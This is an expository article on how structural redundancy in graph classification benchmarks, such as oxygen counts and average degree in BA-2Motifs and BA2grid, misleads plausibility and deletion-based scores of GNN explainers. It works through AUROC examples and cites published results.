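# Structural redundancy in graph classification benchmarks and its effect on the evaluation of explanations

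## Graph classifiers, explainers and how explainers are scored

Graph classification assigns a label to a whole graph, meaning a network of connected items. An example is predicting from a molecule's atoms and bonds whether it causes genetic mutations. The usual tool is the graph neural network (GNN), which, like other neural networks, outputs a prediction but no explanation. Researchers have therefore built explainers, methods that score the parts of a graph by their importance to a model's prediction. To check whether an explainer works, they often run it on graphs where they believe they know the reason for the label, such as a particular chemical group in a mutagenic molecule.

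Many of these datasets have structural redundancy, meaning that node features and graph structure, or two structural properties, hold the same information about the class, so a model can use either to predict it. For example, a model can predict the class from a motif (a small connected pattern of nodes and edges) or from a cruder property, such as the number of oxygen atoms or the size of the graph. This redundancy can make an explainer's score too high or too low for its quality.

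### From a molecule to a prediction

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them. In a molecule, the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges. Nitromethane, for example, is a small molecule containing a nitro group, which is a nitrogen atom with two oxygens attached. Leaving out the hydrogens, it has four nodes (one carbon, one nitrogen, two oxygens) and three edges, which join the nitrogen to each of the other atoms. Each node has node features, the data attached to it. In this example, the features are a vector giving the type of atom, with (1,0,0) for carbon, (0,1,0) for nitrogen and (0,0,1) for oxygen. Graph structure means which nodes are joined by edges.

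A GNN starts from these vectors and repeatedly updates each one from its neighbours' vectors, a procedure known as message passing. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) fitted at least eight earlier models into this one framework. In the notation of Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, layer $k$ computes

$$a_v^{(k)} = \text{AGGREGATE}^{(k)}\left(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\right), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}^{(k)}\left(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)}\right)$$

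where $h_v^{(0)}$ is the feature vector of node $v$ and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. AGGREGATE boils the neighbours' vectors down to one, usually by a sum, mean or maximum. COMBINE merges the result with the node's own vector. After $k$ layers a node's vector can reflect anything within $k$ steps of it. To classify the whole graph, the model then pools the node vectors into a single vector,

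$$h_G = \text{READOUT}\left(\{h_v^{(K)} : v \in G\}\right)$$

and a final classifier turns $h_G$ into class probabilities.

This design doesn't force the model to use the edges. One common type of layer multiplies a node's own vector by a weight matrix $W_1$, multiplies the sum of its neighbours' vectors by a second matrix $W_2$, and adds the two results. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) includes this type of layer in its comparison. If training drives $W_2$ to zero, the neighbours' vectors no longer affect the result. Sum pooling then adds up the atoms' vectors, and in the simplest case, where $W_1$ leaves vectors unchanged, nitromethane becomes (1,1,2), for one carbon, one nitrogen and two oxygens.

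Methyl nitrite has the same atoms in a chain, carbon–oxygen–nitrogen–oxygen, with no nitro group, and it also pools to (1,1,2). If both matrices instead leave vectors unchanged, one layer of message passing followed by sum pooling gives (2,4,4) for nitromethane and (2,3,5) for methyl nitrite. A model that uses the edges can therefore tell the two molecules apart, but training on a set without such pairs does little to make it learn the difference.

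Some architectures make counting even easier. Xu and colleagues' Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) pools the node vectors at every layer, including the unchanged input features, and passes all the results to the classifier. Raw atom counts therefore reach the classifier whatever the later layers do. *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (Errica, Podda and colleagues, 2019) also uses these counts, in a baseline that totals the atoms of each type in a molecule and feeds the totals to a small network. On some datasets, the paper's structure-agnostic baselines, which receive node features but no edges, did better than the GNNs.

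Xu and colleagues showed that sum pooling keeps the full count of each node type, mean pooling keeps only the proportions, and max pooling keeps only which types are present. Even when all nodes have the same feature, summing a constant 1 over them gives the number of nodes in the graph, and one round of message passing followed by a mean can give one plus the average degree (the average number of edges at a node).

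### What an explainer returns

An explainer takes a trained GNN and one input graph, and returns a mask that gives a score to every node or every edge, and in some methods to the features too. For nitromethane, a node mask might give 0.9 to the nitrogen, 0.8 to each oxygen and 0.1 to the carbon. This is a soft mask. Applying a cut-off turns it into a hard mask, which contains only ones and zeros. Longa and colleagues give each node the average score of its edges, so that they can compare methods that score edges with methods that score nodes.

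*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) learns a mask that gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1. It tunes these weights by gradient descent so that the masked graph keeps the model's original prediction. Penalty terms favour a small mask with weights near 0 or 1, and a second mask selects the important node features.

Integrated Gradients comes from outside graph learning. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a neutral baseline input $x'$ (for graphs, often all zeros), move in a straight line to the real input $x$, and accumulate the gradient of the model's output $F$ along the way:

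$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores add up to exactly $F(x) - F(x')$, and a node's score is the sum over its features.

Class activation mapping (CAM) computes the mask from the model's last layer. Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, adapted it from image networks to GNNs in which average pooling feeds straight into the classifier. In these models, the score for class $c$ is a sum over nodes, and node $v$ contributes a term proportional to $w_c \cdot h_v^{(K)}$, where $w_c$ holds the classifier's weights for that class. CAM uses this term as the node's score, with negative values set to zero. A node's last-layer vector also contains information from its neighbourhood, so a high score on an atom can reflect the atoms around it.

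Single-node deletion is the crudest of these methods. For each node in turn, it removes only that node and its edges, reruns the model and records how far the predicted probability falls. Ying and colleagues use the same idea to explain what makes a node important to a prediction.

### The usual evaluation

Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025), in *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks*, set out the standard procedure in four steps:

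1. Choose or generate a dataset whose graphs come with an annotated motif, the ground-truth explanation: the part of the graph that the makers of the benchmark take to determine its class.
2. Train a GNN on the classification task until it reaches high test accuracy.
3. Run the explainer on the trained GNN and a set of test graphs to get a mask for each graph.
4. Measure how well the masks match the annotations.

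The Grid dataset of Longa and colleagues is a typical example of step one. They generated 1,000 random graphs and attached a three-by-three grid of nodes to half of them. Graphs with a grid form the positive class, and the grid is the annotation. They also made the random part of the positive graphs nine nodes smaller on average, so that the grid's presence could not be inferred from the size of the graph. For real molecules, the annotation has to come from chemists' knowledge of which groups cause the property in question, which is why few annotated molecular datasets exist.

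Step two determines which models are explained and which graphs are scored. Longa and colleagues explain only models with at least 95% training accuracy, to avoid drawing explanations from models that learned nothing sensible, and they score only the graphs that the model classifies correctly. Fontanesi and colleagues likewise used models with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of at least 0.92.

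For step four the common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen node from the annotated motif has a higher score than a randomly chosen node outside it, with ties counting as half. With $M$ for the motif's nodes, $R$ for the rest and $s$ for the explainer's scores,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|M|\,|R|} \sum_{i \in M} \sum_{j \in R} \left( \mathbb{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s_i = s_j] \right)$$

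Suppose an explainer gives 0.9 to the nitrogen in nitromethane and 0.4 to everything else. The annotated nitro group has three atoms and only the carbon lies outside it, so there are three pairs to compare. The nitrogen outranks the carbon and the two oxygens tie with it. Each tie counts as half a win, so the AUROC is 2/3. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It is 1 when every motif node outranks every node outside the motif, 0.5 on average for random scores, and 0 when the ranking is reversed.

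An explainer can score near zero. On one of the 15 molecular datasets that Fontanesi and colleagues built, saliency, which uses the plain gradient, scored 0.018, while CAM scored 1.000. Both were explaining the same GNN, which had a perfect F1 score on the test graphs. Random masks scored between 0.43 and 0.53 across the 15 datasets.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and deletion scores

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language models, distinguishes between an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to humans, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can have either without the other, and the paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case, at least where faithfulness has legal consequences.

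In work on graphs, plausibility has the narrower meaning of how well the mask matches the ground-truth explanation, usually measured by AUROC. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) still uses this comparison on two datasets with annotated explanations, and treats faithfulness separately.

Faithfulness is harder to measure because there is no annotation of what the model did. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) attributes this to the rarity of known correct explanations outside synthetic data. But the difficulty also arises in synthetic data, because the makers know how they assigned the labels, but the model may have learned another way to predict them.

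The usual substitute is a deletion score, a measure of how far the prediction changes when someone removes the explanation, or everything else, from the graph. Many papers call it fidelity, as Pope and colleagues did. Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022), in *BAGEL*, use two versions. For a graph $G$, an explanation $G'$ and the model's predicted probability $f_c$ for class $c$,

$$\text{sufficiency} = f_c(G) - f_c(G'), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f_c(G) - f_c(G \setminus G')$$

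A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, despite the name, because the explanation alone is enough to keep the prediction. It also has a high comprehensiveness score, because removing it changes the prediction substantially. Soft masks need a cut-off before they can be scored, so Rathee and colleagues average the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the mask. Longa and colleagues average over 99 evenly spaced cut-offs.

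These scores need no annotation, but computing them means running the model on graphs with parts removed, which are unlike any in its training data. The scores also favour some explainers by construction. When the explanation is a single node, comprehensiveness is the same quantity that single-node deletion computes. GNNExplainer optimises something close to sufficiency.

Plausibility and fidelity scores can rank explainers differently. In Longa and colleagues' graph classification experiments, the pair of GNN and explainer that ranked highest overall on plausibility used plain gradients on edges, while the pair that ranked highest on fidelity used the same type of GNN with Integrated Gradients.

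### The assumption behind the annotation

Researchers who judge an explainer by plausibility assume that an accurate model uses the annotated motif. Longa and colleagues nearly state this assumption when they measure plausibility against "a ground-truth concept that an accurate GNN is expected to have learned".

The annotation does not depend on the model's weights. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a generator of synthetic graphs for a related task, node classification. The generator produces each ground-truth explanation from the graph and the number of GNN layers, marking the planted motif nodes within that many hops of the node being classified. Two GNNs with the same number of layers but different weights would therefore get the same "correct" explanation.

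Using plausibility to measure faithfulness assumes that the model uses the annotated nodes. Let $a$ be the annotated set of nodes and $u$ the set that the model used. (This is a simplification, as a model may not use a clearly defined set of nodes.) Plausibility compares the explainer's scores with $a$, and faithfulness concerns their match with $u$, which is unknown. If $u = a$, the two comparisons give the same number for every explainer, so plausibility is a good stand-in for faithfulness. If $u$ and $a$ differ, an explainer that returns exactly $u$ is faithful but gets an AUROC below 1 against the annotation, while one that returns $a$ without using the model gets 1.

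A low plausibility score has at least two possible causes. *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* reports that, on one dataset, GNNExplainer averaged 0.72 and Integrated Gradients 0.22 when both were applied to a GIN. Integrated Gradients may have misidentified the nodes the GIN relied on, or the GIN may have relied on nodes outside the motif, which Integrated Gradients correctly identified. GNNExplainer's higher score does not show which explanation is correct, since GNNExplainer could be the unfaithful method.

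The problem is older than GNN explainers. Sundararajan and colleagues considered scoring image explanations by how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, but noted that context can matter too. For an image of a cabbage butterfly, their method also highlighted the leaf. They could not find an empirical test that separated a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method, so they derived their method from axioms. Rathee and colleagues treat plausibility as a test of whether the GNN is right for the right reasons, which assumes that the explainer is faithful. They object to calling a match with human reasons "accuracy".

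High accuracy in step two does not guarantee that $u = a$, because accuracy depends only on the model's outputs. Fontanesi and colleagues cite earlier work in which different GNN architectures, all trained to perfect accuracy on synthetic data, relied on equally valid explanations that differed from the annotated ones. Their own datasets guarantee that a GNN can learn the annotated motif, but not that it will. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), reviewing a 2021 critique by Faber and colleagues, adds that an explainer will never find a motif that the GNN does not use. It also notes that a trivial rule, such as marking the nearest nodes, can score well with no connection to the GNN's reasoning.

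For example, suppose that every molecule with a nitro group in some dataset has at least two oxygens, and no other molecule does. A model that only counts oxygens is then as accurate as one that recognises the group. A faithful explainer applied to the oxygen-counting model would highlight every oxygen in the molecule but not the nitrogen. Leaving out the nitrogen and highlighting any oxygens outside the nitro group would both lower the explainer's plausibility score.

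## How overlapping class information misleads an explanation score: a worked example

A model can count oxygens instead of recognising nitro groups only if oxygen count and the presence of nitro groups are correlated in the data. This redundancy takes three forms: between features and structure, between two structural properties, and between several copies of the same evidence in one graph.

### Three forms of redundancy

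Counting oxygen atoms requires only node features, whereas recognising a nitro group also requires the bonds. Redundancy between features and structure appears to be common. *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks* (2024) compared graph methods with a well-tuned network that received only node features, on seven widely used graph learning datasets. Using the graph structure brought little benefit on five of them, which the paper attributes to the features already containing much of the information in the graph.

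Dataset makers can avoid this overlap. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) describes a task with nine classes, each combining one of three halogens with one of three positions. The halogen is encoded only in the node features and the position only in the structure. A model without edges can narrow the nine classes to three by identifying the halogen, but it can't determine the position.

Two structural properties can also carry the same class information. Planting a motif adds nodes and edges, so the size of a graph or its average degree may predict the class as well as the motif does. Longa and colleagues adjusted their Grid dataset to remove the overlap with size. A structure-agnostic baseline receives no edges, so it cannot detect an overlap between a motif and average degree. A dataset may therefore contain redundancy even when that baseline has low accuracy.

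The third form is repeated evidence within one graph. A molecule may have two nitro groups when the model needs only one. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) warns that if a graph has several correct explanations, comparing an explainer's output with just one of them can make the explainer look worse than it is.

Evidence can also repeat within a single motif. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, summarising the critique by Faber and colleagues, notes that when part of a motif is enough for the correct output, nobody should expect an explainer to find the rest. The "house", a common planted motif, is a square with a triangle for a roof. If no other class contains triangles, a model needs only the three roof nodes to identify the class. An explainer that marks exactly those three of the five house nodes gets an AUROC of 0.8, however large the rest of the graph is.

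*NuGraph2 with Explainability* (2025) found a similar problem in NuGraph2, a GNN for particle-physics data. The study pruned edges from the most connected nodes to see how many the model could lose before its performance fell. It concluded that many edges were redundant, which supported its hypothesis that redundancy limits the use of mask-based explainers on this model.

### Measuring the overlap

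Information theory offers a way to measure how much two cues overlap. The mutual information $I(Y;B)$ is the average reduction in uncertainty about $Y$, in bits, from learning $B$. Let $Y$ be the class, $B$ a count-based cue (such as whether a molecule has at least two oxygens) and $M$ the presence of the motif. Then

$$\text{overlap} = I(Y;B) + I(Y;M) - I(Y;B,M)$$

The last term is the information from both cues together. Adding the first two terms counts any shared information twice, and subtracting the last term leaves it counted once.

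If the two classes are equally common, the class holds 1 bit of information. When each cue alone determines the class, each gives the full bit, and the two together also give 1 bit. The overlap is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the count were unrelated to the class and the motif still determined the class, the overlap would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

This quantity, known as co-information, is not a pure measure of redundancy. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, divided the information in two cues into four parts. Redundant information $R$ is available from either cue, unique information ($U_B$ or $U_M$) from only one of them, and synergistic information $S$ only from the two in combination. In these terms,

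$$I(Y;B) = R + U_B, \qquad I(Y;M) = R + U_M, \qquad I(Y;B,M) = R + U_B + U_M + S$$

Substituting these into the definition gives

$$\text{overlap} = R - S$$

The overlap is negative when synergy exceeds redundancy. For example, suppose a graph belongs to the positive class when it has exactly one of two independent cues, each present in half of the graphs. Neither cue alone helps predict the class, but together they determine it, so the overlap is −1 bit.

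Redundancy can also be present when the overlap is zero. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) gives an example in which two variables share one bit of information about the target and provide a second bit only in combination, so the redundancy and synergy cancel out. A positive overlap is easier to interpret because synergy cannot be negative, so redundancy must be at least as large as the overlap.

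When each cue alone determines the class, the motif's information, $R + U_M$, is already the full bit, so $U_B$ and the synergy $S$ are both zero. The same reasoning applied to the other cue shows that $U_M$ is zero, so $R$ is exactly 1 bit.

In other cases the split depends on the definition of redundancy. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) gives the example of a target that is positive only when two independent inputs, each present half the time, occur together. The overlap is −0.189 bits, and established definitions put the redundancy between 0 and 0.311 bits.

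The formula simplifies if the motif determines the class, as the benchmark's makers claim. The count then adds no information about the class beyond what the motif provides, so $I(Y;B,M) = I(Y;M)$ and the overlap equals $I(Y;B)$, which is all the information the count gives about the class. Researchers can therefore measure the overlap by testing how well the count alone predicts the class.

*Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information* (Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta, 2025) proves a matching result for graph classification. It divides each graph into a part that causes the label and a spurious part that merely correlates with it. If the causal part fully determines the label, the spurious part has no unique information about the label but may have redundant information. The paper also shows that if the causal part only partly determines the label, and the spurious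 part depends on the label itself, the spurious part can be more informative than the causal part. A count could then be a better guide to the class than the annotated motif.

When both cues are imperfect, their individual accuracies do not determine the overlap between them. Suppose the classes are balanced and each cue gives the right class for 90% of the graphs in each class. Van Santen and colleagues put the overlap at 0.531 bits if the cues always fail on the same graphs, but 0.320 bits if their errors are independent. With independent errors, a model can gain by using both cues.

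The overlap is a property of the dataset. An overlap of 1 bit means that a model could use the count instead of the motif without losing accuracy, but it does not show which of the two a trained GNN uses.

### Scoring explanations of a ten-atom molecule

In a constructed dataset, half of the molecules have a nitro group and are positive, and the other half have at most one oxygen and are negative. Real nitro compounds do not divide so neatly. A model that tests for "at least two oxygens" is always right, so the oxygen test and the nitro group carry the same 1 bit of information about the class.

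One positive molecule has a ring of six carbons, a nitro group and a hydroxyl group, which is an oxygen with a hydrogen attached. It has ten atoms, not counting hydrogens. The annotation marks the nitrogen and two oxygens of the nitro group, leaving the other seven atoms unmarked. This gives 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of marked and unmarked atoms for the AUROC.

Suppose an explainer faithfully reports what the model uses, giving 1 to each of the three oxygens and 0 to everything else. The pairs come out as follows:

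- Each of the two nitro oxygens outranks all six carbons, which gives 12 wins.
- Each nitro oxygen ties with the hydroxyl oxygen. These two ties count as 1.
- The nitrogen ties with the six carbons, which counts as 3.
- The nitrogen ranks below the hydroxyl oxygen, which counts as 0.

The AUROC is 16/21, or about 0.76. An explainer that always marks the nitro group gets 1.0.

If the researchers had instead trained a model that recognises nitro groups, a faithful explainer would mark the whole group and get 1.0. The faithful explainer's score therefore depends on which of two equally accurate models they trained, while the explainer that always marks the nitro group gets 1.0 with either model.

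The score also depends on the molecule. With $h$ hydroxyl groups on the ring, the faithful explainer's AUROC is

$$\frac{15 + h}{18 + 3h}$$

This gives 0.83 with no hydroxyl group, 0.76 with one and 0.67 with three. The explanation is equally faithful each time.

Some real explainers would behave like the faithful one here. If the model's output rises smoothly with the number of oxygens, Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gives each oxygen a third of the total and every other atom zero. Plain gradients do worse because they measure how the output would respond to a small change in an atom's features, and raising the "oxygen" entry has the same effect on a carbon as on an oxygen. All ten atoms therefore tie, and the AUROC is 0.5.

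Scoring edges instead of nodes doesn't help. Ying and colleagues treat the annotated edges as the correct answers and the explainer's edge weights as predictions. The oxygen-counting model uses no edges, so a faithful explainer gives all ten bonds the same weight and again scores 0.5.

### Deleting atoms from the same molecule

Single-node deletion fails because the molecule has one more oxygen than a positive prediction requires. Deleting any one oxygen leaves two, and deleting a carbon or the nitrogen leaves all three, so the prediction stays positive. Every atom therefore scores zero, and the AUROC is 0.5. Without the hydroxyl group, deleting either nitro oxygen would flip the prediction, and the AUROC would be 0.83.

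Averaging over many deletions solves the problem of the spare oxygen. Suppose we delete the atoms one at a time in random order. The prediction flips when the second oxygen is deleted, and each of the three oxygens is equally likely to be the second. Each therefore gets an average score of 1/3, and all other atoms get zero. These scores correctly identify what the model uses, but the AUROC rises only to 0.76 because the annotation still marks only the nitro group.

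Researchers can also delete or keep a whole group of atoms. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) holds that a good explanation should be both sufficient and necessary. The nitro group passes both tests, even though the model uses neither the nitrogen nor any bond. Keeping only the group leaves two oxygens and a positive prediction, while deleting it leaves one oxygen and a negative prediction.

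Other sets of atoms pass as well:

| Atoms marked | AUROC | Prediction without them | Prediction from them alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three oxygens | 0.76 | Negative | Positive |
| The nitro group | 1.00 | Negative | Positive |
| One nitro oxygen and the hydroxyl oxygen | 0.60 | Negative | Positive |
| The six carbons | 0.07 | Positive | Negative |

If the model outputs a probability of 1 for positive molecules and 0 for negative ones, the first three explanations all get perfect deletion scores of 0 for sufficiency and 1 for comprehensiveness. These scores correctly rule out the carbons, but they cannot distinguish the atoms the model uses from a group that merely contains enough of them. The nitrogen is credited only because it is grouped with two oxygens.

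More specific changes would show that the model does not recognise nitro groups. Replacing the nitrogen with a carbon does not affect its prediction, and neither does removing every bond while keeping the atoms. A model that recognises nitro groups would change its prediction in both cases. The original dataset cannot show this because every molecule in it with two oxygens also has a nitro group.

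### A conjecture about redundancy in BA3

In *Towards Explanation for Unsupervised Graph-Level Representation Learning*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2022) raised feature–structure redundancy as a threat to evaluation after an unexpected result. They studied GNNs that learn without labels to turn each graph into a vector, which a separate classifier can use. Their explainer searches for a small subgraph that preserves as much information as possible about that vector.

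Zheng and colleagues used BA3, a synthetic dataset of 3,000 graphs. Each is a random graph with one motif attached (a house, a cycle or a grid), and the type of motif is the class. To test an explanation, they kept only the highest-scoring edges, passed the reduced graphs through the GNN and trained a classifier on the resulting vectors. One of the GNNs, Infograph, still performed well with only 30% of the edges. They took this to mean that Infograph did not need complete motifs.

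They suggested that node features might repeat information in the graph structure, and warned that such redundancy "may jeopardize the evaluation of explanation methods", citing Faber and colleagues. They did not test this conjecture and left the design of more suitable datasets to future work.

Their results have other possible explanations. A BA3 graph has about 30 edges on average, so 30% is about nine, enough to include all six edges of a house. But the explainer's top five edges included only 27% of the motif's edges on average, so it does not seem to have concentrated on the motifs. (The most it could have included is five of a house's six edges, or 83%.) Part of a motif might also be enough to tell the three classes apart. In that case, the repeated evidence would be within the structure and would not involve the features. Zheng and colleagues also trained new classifiers on the reduced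 graphs, and those classifiers could have learned from any difference between classes in the edges the explainer selected.

Later code makes their conjecture more plausible. Graph and Geometric Learning's *D4Explainer* (2023), the code for another explainer, includes a loader for BA-3motif, a dataset of the same design. The data file assigns each node one of four structural roles. The loader represents the role as a vector with a single 1, multiplies it by 0.25 and adds random noise between 0 and 0.75 to each entry. Only the entry for the node's own role can exceed 0.75, and for about a third of the nodes it does, so their roles can be identified from features alone. If some roles occur only in certain motifs, a model could predict part of the class information without using any edges. Zheng and colleagues may have used different features, so training a structure-agnostic baseline on their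 version of BA3 would be a more direct test.

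## Generated graphs with planted motifs: the average-degree rule

Some datasets similar to BA3 have a shortcut in the graph structure itself, the best-documented being average degree. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda, in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks* (2024), examined four synthetic datasets with planted motifs and found that a cut-off on average degree perfectly separates the classes in three of them. A model can therefore reach 100% accuracy on these three without recognising any motif, and their experiment suggests that some models do.

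### Trees with motifs attached

All four datasets start from Barabási–Albert (BA) graphs, which are random graphs that grow one node at a time. Each new node tends to link to nodes that already have many edges, so a few nodes become hubs. The published edge counts are consistent with each new node adding a single edge. In that case, the random part is a tree (a connected graph with no cycles), and one more edge joins it to each motif.

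| Dataset | Class 0 | Class 1 | Average degree, class 0 | Average degree, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | Five-node cycle | House | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| BA2grid | No motif | 3×3 grid | 1.87–1.93 | 2.20–2.40 |
| GridHouse | Grid or house | Grid and house | 2.06–2.30 | 2.34–2.50 |
| HouseColors | At least one blue house | At least one green house | 2.03–2.35 | 2.03–2.35 |

Nodes in HouseColors are blue, green or red. In the other three datasets every node has the same feature, so all the class information is in the structure.

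### Counting edges

A BA-2Motifs graph consists of a 20-node tree joined by one edge to a five-node motif, either a cycle or a house. The tree has 19 edges and the cycle has five, so with the joining edge, a graph with a cycle motif has 25 edges on 25 nodes. Each edge adds one to the degree of two nodes, so the average degree is 2 × 25 / 25 = 2.00. A house has six edges, which gives 26 edges in total and an average degree of 52/25 = 2.08. Any cut-off between 2.00 and 2.08 classifies every graph correctly, so average degree carries the full 1 bit of class information, as the motif does.

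The same count works for the other datasets. If a connected graph has $n$ nodes and $c$ more edges than a tree of that size, its average degree is

$$\bar{d} = \frac{2(n - 1 + c)}{n} = 2 + \frac{2(c-1)}{n}$$

A cycle contributes 1 to $c$, a house 2 and a three-by-three grid 4. In GridHouse, a graph with both motifs has $c = 6$, while a graph with only the grid has $c = 4$. The gap in average degree between the classes is narrow (2.30 to 2.34) and depends on the graph sizes. A grid on an eight-node tree would have an average degree of 2.35, above that of some graphs with both motifs.

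Copies of BA-2Motifs may differ slightly from the recipe. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) lists averages of 25.00 nodes and 25.48 edges for 500 graphs of each class. The recipe gives an average of 25.5 edges, so this copy is about 20 edges short across its 1,000 graphs. If some house graphs lack an edge, the cut-off would misclassify them but still classify about 98% of the dataset correctly.

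Average degree is easy for many GNNs to compute but harder for simpler models. In *GraphChef*, Müller, Faber and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary decision trees on BA-2Motifs as a baseline. Without any information about edges, the trees were right 50% of the time, which is chance. When they also received the number of nodes of each degree, accuracy rose to 82%. A linear classifier with the same input could separate the classes perfectly, because average degree is a weighted sum of the counts. A decision tree splits on one count at a time, so it can only approximate that sum.

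### Matching the sizes

BA2grid has the same design as the size-matched Grid dataset of Longa and colleagues. Negative graphs have 15 to 30 nodes, and positive graphs have a tree of 6 to 21 nodes plus the nine-node grid.

This removes the difference in size but not in average degree. By the formula above, a tree averages $2 - 2/n$ and a tree with a grid averages $2 + 6/n$, so the first is below 2 and the second above it at any size. For 15 to 30 nodes, the formula gives 1.87 to 1.93 for trees and 2.20 to 2.40 for trees with a grid, the same ranges that Fontanesi and colleagues measured in BA2grid. To match the averages, the makers would have to add edges to the negative graphs, which could create squares that resemble part of a grid.

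Longa and colleagues reasoned that the grid, or part of it, was the only subgraph that could distinguish the classes, because both classes had the same kind of random part. They noted that a single square would be enough to tell the classes apart. Their argument holds for subgraphs, but it does not rule out average degree, which is a property of the whole graph.

The training results cannot show whether the models used the grid or the average degree. Three architectures reached 100% accuracy on Grid, while GraphSAGE and GAT, which average over a node's neighbours, never reached the required 95%. When every node has the same feature, the average over neighbours is the same for every node, so these two architectures could detect neither the grid nor the average degree.

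### Three architectures with perfect accuracy

Fontanesi and colleagues wanted to know whether different architectures learn different rules from the same data. They compared three:

- GIN, which sums the vectors of a node and its neighbours and passes the result through a small trained network.
- GC, the type of layer with separate weight matrices for a node and its neighbours.
- Graph Echo State Network (GESN), which applies message passing repeatedly with random weights that are never trained. Training affects only how the model turns the resulting node vectors into a prediction.

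They trained each architecture on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the remaining 20%. The selected models all reached 100% accuracy on the training, validation and test graphs. They then ran GNNExplainer, Integrated Gradients, CAM and a random baseline, and measured plausibility by AUROC against the planted motifs.

On HouseColors, Integrated Gradients and CAM scored at least 0.947 for all three architectures. On the other datasets they scored between 0.823 and 1.0 for GIN and GC, but only between 0.696 and 0.808 for GESN. Fontanesi and colleagues traced this gap to average degree. They then defined a second ground truth as all nodes with a degree above 3, reasoning that these nodes pull the average towards class 1. The table shows plausibility against each ground truth.

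| Dataset | Model | Integrated Gradients: motif | Integrated Gradients: high-degree nodes | CAM: motif | CAM: high-degree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | GESN | 0.776 | 1.0 | 0.769 | 1.0 |
| BA-2Motifs | GIN | 1.0 | 0.412 | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| BA-2Motifs | GC | 0.893 | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.965 |
| BA2grid | GESN | 0.808 | 1.0 | 0.806 | 1.0 |
| BA2grid | GIN | 0.863 | 1.0 | 0.954 | 0.822 |
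| BA2grid | GC | 0.904 | 0.952 | 1.0 | 0.731 |
| GridHouse | GESN | 0.777 | 0.987 | 0.696 | 1.0 |
| GridHouse | GIN | 0.834 | 1.0 | 0.903 | 0.847 |
| GridHouse | GC | 0.823 | 1.0 | 0.953 | 0.9 |

The contrast between GESN and GIN is clearest on BA-2Motifs. With Integrated Gradients, GESN's score rises from 0.776 when explanations are compared with the motif to 1.0 when they are compared with the high-degree nodes, while GIN's score falls from 1.0 to 0.412. The dataset, explainer and accuracy are the same, so the difference must come from the models.

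Both patterns are close to what simple rules would produce. If a model adds up the degrees of all nodes, Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline scores each node in proportion to its degree, because every node has the same feature. A typical 20-node tree might have 12 nodes of degree 1, four of degree 2, two of degree 3 and two hubs. Ranking the whole graph by degree puts the hubs first, which gives an AUROC of 1.0 against the high-degree nodes. It also puts the motif's nodes above the many nodes of degree 1, so the AUROC against the motif is 0.79 for a house and 0.73 for a cycle. The average, 0.76, is close to GESN's 0.776.

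Suppose an explainer ranks the five motif nodes first and the rest in random order. Each hub then ranks below the five motif nodes and, on average, above half of the other 18, which gives an AUROC of 9/23, or 0.39. GIN's 0.412 is therefore about what one would expect if Integrated Gradients found the motif and treated the hubs like any other tree node.

### Limits of the inference

Fontanesi and colleagues call their results "experimental proof" that the architectures learn different rules. The average-degree rule is beyond doubt because it follows from counting edges, but it is less certain which models use it.

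They defined the second ground truth after examining the explanations, and then scored the same explanations against it. They also chose to count only nodes of degree 4 or more as relevant, although a node of degree 3 also raises an average above 2. Every node contributes to an average, so no subset of nodes is the obvious explanation for a prediction based on one. Even so, scores of 0.987 to 1.0 for GESN with two explainers on three datasets would be hard to get by chance.

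The two explainers also disagree about some models. For GIN on BA2grid, Integrated Gradients matches the high-degree nodes perfectly, whereas CAM matches the grid better. Fontanesi and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients favours high-degree nodes when node features carry no information, because those nodes influence the output most. If so, a perfect score against the high-degree nodes can partly reflect the explainer's bias towards them.

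Explanations of some models score high against both ground truths. For GC on BA-2Motifs, Integrated Gradients scores 0.893 against the motif and 0.958 against the high-degree nodes. A single ranking can do well on both even though the two sets of nodes barely overlap. For example, a ranking that puts two hubs first, then the house, then everything else has an AUROC of 0.9 against the house and 1.0 against the hubs. GC might use both cues, or it might use only one while the explainer adds the other. Fontanesi and colleagues group GC with GIN as a model that prefers the motif, but on this dataset its scores move in the same direction as GESN's.

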